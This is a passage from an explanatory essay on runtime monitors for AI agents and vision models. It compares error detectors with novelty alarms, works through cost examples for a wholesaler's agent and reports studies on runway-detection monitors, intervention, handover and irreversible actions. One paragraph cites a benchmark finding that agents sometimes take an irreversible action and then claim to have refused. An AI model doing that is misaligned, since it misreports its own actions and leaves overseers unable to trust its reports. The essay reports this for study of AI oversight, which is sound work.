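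The agent then has to publish the change. The company has just replaced its publishing tool. The old tool used the test server unless told otherwise, while the new one uses the live shop. The agent may be unsure which options to give, or it may confidently treat the new tool like the old one. Suppose the signals are as follows:

| Signal | Wrong condition | New tool, agent unsure | New tool, agent confidently wrong |
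|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| Most common answer in ten samples | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Tool on the validated list | Yes | No | No |
| Similarity to past successful runs | High | Low | Low |
| Repetition | None | Rises if the agent keeps retrying | None |

With a threshold of 0.90 on token probability or stated confidence, the monitor would stop the agent only in the middle column. Checking against the list of validated tools would stop it in both columns with the new tool, whatever its confidence. This check would also stop an agent that had read the manual and chosen the right options, which would be a false alarm for failure detection. The wholesaler could avoid repeating the false alarm by testing the new tool and adding it to the list.

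None of the signals in the table responds to the incorrect condition in the code, because the edit is routine, the agent is confident and every sample contains the same mistake. A probe might detect it, but only if it had learned from similar errors. As Lin and colleagues also note, developers can run code, unlike most other kinds of output. A test with an order of exactly 100 euros would catch the mistake without any estimate of confidence or novelty.

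## Which failure deserves more attention

Human checks are expensive, so whoever builds a monitor has to decide how many to spend on confident errors and how many on novel situations. The answer depends on how often each failure occurs, what it costs, how well the monitor can detect it, and what anyone can do after the alarm. Multiplying these four factors gives the loss that a monitor prevents:

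number of errors × cost per error × share detected × share of the cost that the response avoids

If one factor is close to zero, the others hardly matter. For example, an alarm that detects every dropped block, but only after the robot has dropped it, does not prevent any drops.

### An agent that takes 10,000 actions

Suppose the wholesaler's agent takes 10,000 actions over 50 working days, 2 percent of them in novel situations. It gets 3 percent of its actions wrong in familiar situations and 30 percent wrong in novel ones. It therefore makes 294 errors in 9,800 familiar situations and 60 errors in 200 novel ones. An action is ten times as likely to be wrong in a novel situation, but about five out of six errors happen in familiar ones.

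A perfect novelty alarm would fire 200 times and catch all 60 errors in novel situations. For one network on CIFAR-10, MSP caught 57 percent of errors and wrongly flagged 5 percent of correct predictions. An error detector with the same rates on familiar actions would fire about 643 times and catch about 168 errors.

| Monitor | Alarms | Errors caught | Share of all errors | Alarms per error caught |
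|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect novelty alarm | 200 | 60 | 17% | 3.3 |
| Error detector | 643 | 168 | 47% | 3.8 |
| Both | 843 | 228 | 64% | 3.7 |

The error detector catches nearly three times as many errors as the novelty detector, but each of its alarms is slightly less likely to be right. Both are far more efficient than random checks, which would find one error for every 28 actions checked.

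No real novelty alarm is perfect, and because novel actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. If the alarm caught 70 percent of novel actions and wrongly flagged 5 percent of familiar ones, it would fire 630 times, 490 of them for familiar actions. It would catch 42 novel errors and, if its false alarms fell on familiar errors as often as on correct actions, about 15 familiar ones. The clerk would do almost as much work as with the error detector and find a third as many errors.

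Errors on novel actions become the majority of errors when the share of novel actions exceeds 0.03/(0.03 + 0.30), or about 9 percent. A perfect novelty alarm would catch more errors than the error detector once that share passes about 5.4 percent, because the detector misses 43 percent of the errors it targets.

The share of novel actions also changes over time, so a company may want to estimate it while the agent works. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) does this with a novelty detector and a model of the detector's uncertainty. The estimate goes into an event tree, a diagram of possible outcomes and their probabilities, which gives the expected accuracy over a chosen period.

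Severity can reverse the ranking too. If a novel error does ten times as much harm as a familiar one, the 60 novel errors do as much harm as 600 familiar ones, about twice the harm of the 294 familiar errors. The two totals are equal when a novel error does 4.9 times as much harm as a familiar one.

Suppose every error costs 60 euros, every check costs 10, and the clerk corrects every flagged error. The error detector saves about 3,600 euros after the cost of checks, and the perfect novelty alarm saves 1,600. If novel errors cost 600 euros each instead, the novelty alarm saves 34,000.

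### The case for targeting errors directly

The simplest argument for error detection is that wrong outputs cause the losses, whether or not the input is novel. Guérin and colleagues found that even a perfect novelty detector misses errors on familiar inputs. They argue that a proxy makes sense only when the real target is hard to measure, and errors are often easy to measure. The wholesaler can go through last year's payments and count the wrong ones, but has no agreed way to count the novel ones.

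*On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vasiliuk, 2025) found that errors on familiar inputs often account for most of the total risk on popular image benchmarks. Vasiliuk argues that once a model is robust enough to novel inputs, further effort should go into its performance on familiar ones.

These arguments are strong for an agent doing settled, repetitive work. They are weaker when the agent's surroundings change, because the figures for an error detector come from familiar data. The 57 percent in the example does not measure how many of the 60 novel errors the detector would catch. It might catch most of them if the agent becomes less confident in new situations, or almost none if the agent treats a customs declaration as an ordinary invoice. In the comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, the scores that were best for errors were rarely best for unknown classes,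 so a detector's performance on familiar errors may not carry over to novel ones.

A lasting change can also cause many errors at once. The agent in the example takes 200 actions a day, four of them novel. If the largest suppliers switch to a new invoicing system and 40 percent of actions become novel, the agent makes 24 novel errors a day. After ten days it has made 240, close to the 294 familiar errors in the whole 50-day example. An error detector might catch some of them one by one, but a jump from four novelty alarms a day to 80 would reveal their common cause. Fixing that cause after the first day would prevent about 216 of the 240 errors.

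Familiar errors can also repeat. The coding agent's free-shipping mistake, for instance, would affect every order of exactly 100 euros. The argument from lasting change therefore favours novelty detection only where novel errors are more likely than familiar ones to share a cause.

### Rare severe events

Average losses can also hide the events that matter most. Vasiliuk argues that a single failure on a novel input can undermine trust in a model, and that developers should therefore consider the expected maximum risk over a limited number of inputs. That risk depends on how common novel inputs are and how many inputs the model processes.

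Suppose one action in 10,000 leads to a severe novel error that costs 10,000 euros, while familiar errors still cost 60 euros each. Over 10,000 actions, the expected loss is 10,000 euros from the severe error and 17,640 from the familiar ones, so the familiar errors look worse. The largest single loss gives a different picture. The chance of at least one severe error in N actions is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ

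For 100 actions the chance is 1 percent, and the expected largest loss is about 156 euros. For 10,000 actions the chance is 63 percent and the expected largest loss is about 6,340 euros, although the average loss per action is the same. A small trial can therefore go well and still provide little evidence about the risk of using the agent on a large scale.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates how much evidence an error-free record provides. If a company checks n independent cases and finds no errors, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). To show with 95 percent confidence that critical errors, such as a wrong amount or currency, occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, the company would have to check about 2,995 cases and find no critical errors.

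The wholesaler could check about 3,000 familiar actions in 16 working days. At 2 percent novelty, the agent would have to take about 150,000 actions to provide as many novel ones, which would take three years. Even if none of the 200 novel actions in the example contained a severe error, the true rate of severe errors in novel actions could still be as high as 1.5 percent. A longer record would still cover only the kinds of novelty that had already appeared. A company may therefore reasonably check novel situations more than their share of past errors would justify, particularly where one error could be very expensive.

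### Monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested both approaches on a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They divide monitors into three types by the threat each addresses:

- Operational design domain (ODD) monitors check whether the system is working under the conditions it was designed for. The one in this study compared the aircraft's position and angles with set limits, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way.
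- Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors check whether the input resembles the training data. This one measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme.
- Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors look for signs of failure in the model's features or outputs. This one was a version of Outside-the-Box, fitted only to correct detections.

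Unlike the usual classification, this one counts energy and Mahalanobis distance as OMS monitors, alongside MSP, because they all use information from inside the model. Dario and colleagues argue that an alarm from such a score could mean either that the input is unusual or that the model processed an ordinary input incorrectly. An OOD monitor, as they define it, uses only the input, perhaps with data from other sensors.

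The runway model trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the test used 2,212 images of 79 others. An output counted as wrong if the model missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The table gives results as shares of all test images:

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
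| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Dario and colleagues call these columns safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. The OMS monitor caught almost as many errors as the others with less than half the false alarms. Of the images it rejected, 38 percent had wrong outputs, compared with 22 percent for the ODD monitor and 21 percent for the OOD monitor. Since 20 percent of all outputs were wrong, the ODD and OOD monitors did little better on these images than random rejection would have.

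The three monitors together caught 48 percent of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain came close to the sum of their separate gains. But this is weak evidence that each type finds its own kind of error, because three monitors with the same individual catch rates and unrelated rejections would have caught 51 percent.

The second experiment added fog, noise, blur and excess brightness to the images. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor couldn't help. This table shows what share of wrong and right outputs the other two rejected:

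| Images | Model's error rate | OOD: wrong rejected | OOD: right rejected | OMS: wrong rejected | OMS: right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | Over 99% | 12% | 17% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The monitor that targeted errors was the more efficient one on unaltered images, but it failed on noisy ones. Under strong noise, it rejected nearly half of the correct outputs and hardly any of the wrong ones. This is probably because it checks the runways the model reports, so it has nothing to check when noise makes the model miss the runway. The result supports the objection that validating an error detector on familiar data doesn't show that it will work on unfamiliar data.

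The OOD monitor caught every error under noise because it rejected nearly every image. The model was still right on 68 percent of images with light noise, and the monitor rejected almost all of those too. It also missed most errors under medium frosted blur, which apparently left the four image properties close to normal.

Dario and colleagues consider the false alarms acceptable because such corruption is rare, and they recommend that the monitors check the operating conditions first, then the image, then the model. They also say that monitors that reject so many good outputs are not yet ready for safety-critical systems.

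### What to do after an alarm

An agent deciding whether to stop can combine the risks of the two failures, as the optimal rule does by adding the expected loss from an error to the expected loss from a novel input. Once the agent has stopped, the cause matters because the two failures need different remedies.

A confident error calls for an independent check, such as comparing the payment with the purchase order, but no alarm will trigger that check. In the example, the error detector misses 126 familiar errors. The wholesaler can catch these only by requiring checks for certain actions regardless of the score, such as every payment above 5,000 euros.

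*From Evidence to Action* (2026) applies this idea to any tool call that changes data or affects the outside world. Before an agent refunds a duplicate charge, it should have identified the charge, verified that it is a duplicate and confirmed that the conditions for a refund are met. A ledger records which of these facts the agent has established for the right customer and where each came from. The check is based on this evidence, so high confidence can't make up for a missing fact.

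A novel situation calls for new data or a handover to someone who knows the situation. The clerk can process the first customs declaration, and the wholesaler can then test the agent on other declarations and add them to its list of validated document types. New data helps with epistemic uncertainty but not with aleatoric uncertainty, so if an invoice is smudged, the wholesaler should ask the supplier for a clean copy instead.

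An agent may not be able to stop after a novelty alarm. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) points out that a car must still do something after a correct alarm, even if it only continues as before while another model processes the image again. A novelty alarm in a car or an aircraft is therefore only as useful as the fallback it triggers.

Accurate alarms can lower an agent's success rate if the system responds to them poorly. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 94 percent. When the critic raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to its input. On HotpotQA, this cut one model's success rate from 64 percent to at most 38.5 percent. The interventions rescued some failing runs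 but ruined more that would have succeeded.

If p is the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, intervention helps only when

p > d/(r + d)

In a pilot on ALFWorld, the simulated household, intervention rescued 12 percent of failures (r) and ruined 56 percent of successes (d), so the agent had to fail more than 82 percent of the time for intervention to help. It failed 89 percent of the time, and in the full test the success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points. For an agent that fails only 3.5 percent of the time, like the wholesaler's, a response would help only if it rescued failures at more than 27 times the rate at which it ruined successes. A clerk who compares a payment with the purchase order might achieve that, but a warning that interrupts the agent probably won't.

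### When to hand over

Lin and colleagues give the standard rule for handing a decision to an expert. The agent should hand over when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. The table applies the rule to four documents, with a cost of 10 euros for asking the clerk:

| Document | Agent's chance of error | Clerk's chance of error | Cost of an error | Agent's expected loss | Clerk's expected loss plus asking |
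|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged invoice | 25% | 20% | €60 | €15 | €22 |
| Large routine payment | 3% | 1% | €6,000 | €180 | €70 |
| Customs declaration | 30% | 5% | €600 | €180 | €40 |
| Contract in a language the clerk can't read | 30% | 30% | €600 | €180 | €190 |

The agent should hand the large payment over to the clerk, even though it is 97 percent likely to be right about it, and handle the smudged invoice itself, even though it is much less sure of that one. The customs declaration and the contract are both novel and equally risky for the agent, but the clerk can help only with the declaration. The wholesaler should find a translator for the contract or leave that task undone.

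If alarms arrive faster than the clerk can handle them, asking about one document delays another that may be more urgent. The 643 alarms in the example come to about 13 a day, but a sudden change in conditions could multiply that number just when the clerk's help is most useful.

Differences like the one between the declaration and the contract are common in agent runs. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed runs up to a certain step, then tried letting the agent continue, handing over and quitting from there. At the points on ALFWorld where a learned score put the risk of failure above 0.7, handing over was best 46 percent of the time and quitting 48 percent. The score couldn't separate these two groups, and recalibrating it didn't help.

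Zhang and colleagues then trained the same kind of predictor on how well a handover turned out instead of on whether the agent failed. Regret, the average value lost by not choosing the best option, fell from 0.51 to 0.09. That test assumed an ideal expert. A more realistic test used 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert. A controller trained on the outcomes of all three options handed over in 35 percent of runs and succeeded in 45 percent, while one that relied on failure risk handed over in 48 percent and succeeded in 37 percent. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, so the approach matters most where a handover can rescue many failing runs.

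### Irreversible actions

The deferral rule treats each decision separately, but an agent can also wait for more evidence before asking for help. Lin and colleagues describe this as an optimal-stopping problem. Another step may show whether the agent needs help, but it may also do the damage. The agent can wait when a mistake would be easy to correct, such as opening the wrong file. An email to the wrong recipient may be impossible to take back, so the alarm has to come before the agent sends it.

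Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the agent has chosen the wrong recipient for a confidential price list. If it saves the message as a draft, a mistake costs 2 euros to correct, so the expected loss is 20 cents. If it sends the message, a mistake costs 500 euros, so the expected loss is 50 euros, compared with the 10 euros it costs to ask. An alarm is therefore justified only when the agent is about to send the message, even though the chance of error is the same in both cases.

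Agents don't reliably stop themselves in time. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognise when not to act, found that agents sometimes take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused, which it calls post-hoc abstention. A monitor that read only the final message would record a correct refusal. *POLAR* (2026) checks each tool call before execution and blocks it if there is no acceptable way to reverse it. With this check, average reward rose for four of the six agents tested on airline tasks.

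*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing an action: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the third condition if someone has already read it. Even with a saved copy, restoring a file may erase a colleague's later work.

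The researchers sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility and put 21.5 percent in the least reversible one. These labels depend on judgement. When one author reviewed 150 of the tools with AI assistance, only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the original label, and most of the other 73 were more cautious.

Agents seem to take irreversible actions much less often than the range of available tools would suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify almost a million tool calls by agents built on the company's models. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where many mistakes are easy to undo. Anthropic warns that the averages can hide riskier uses.

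At that rate, the wholesaler's 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones. Checking all 80 in advance would cost 800 euros and take fewer checks than either alarm in the example. If irreversible actions go wrong as often as other actions, the checks would prevent about three errors, so they would pay for themselves once an irreversible error costs more than about 280 euros. They would also cover both confident errors and novel situations without requiring a score for either.
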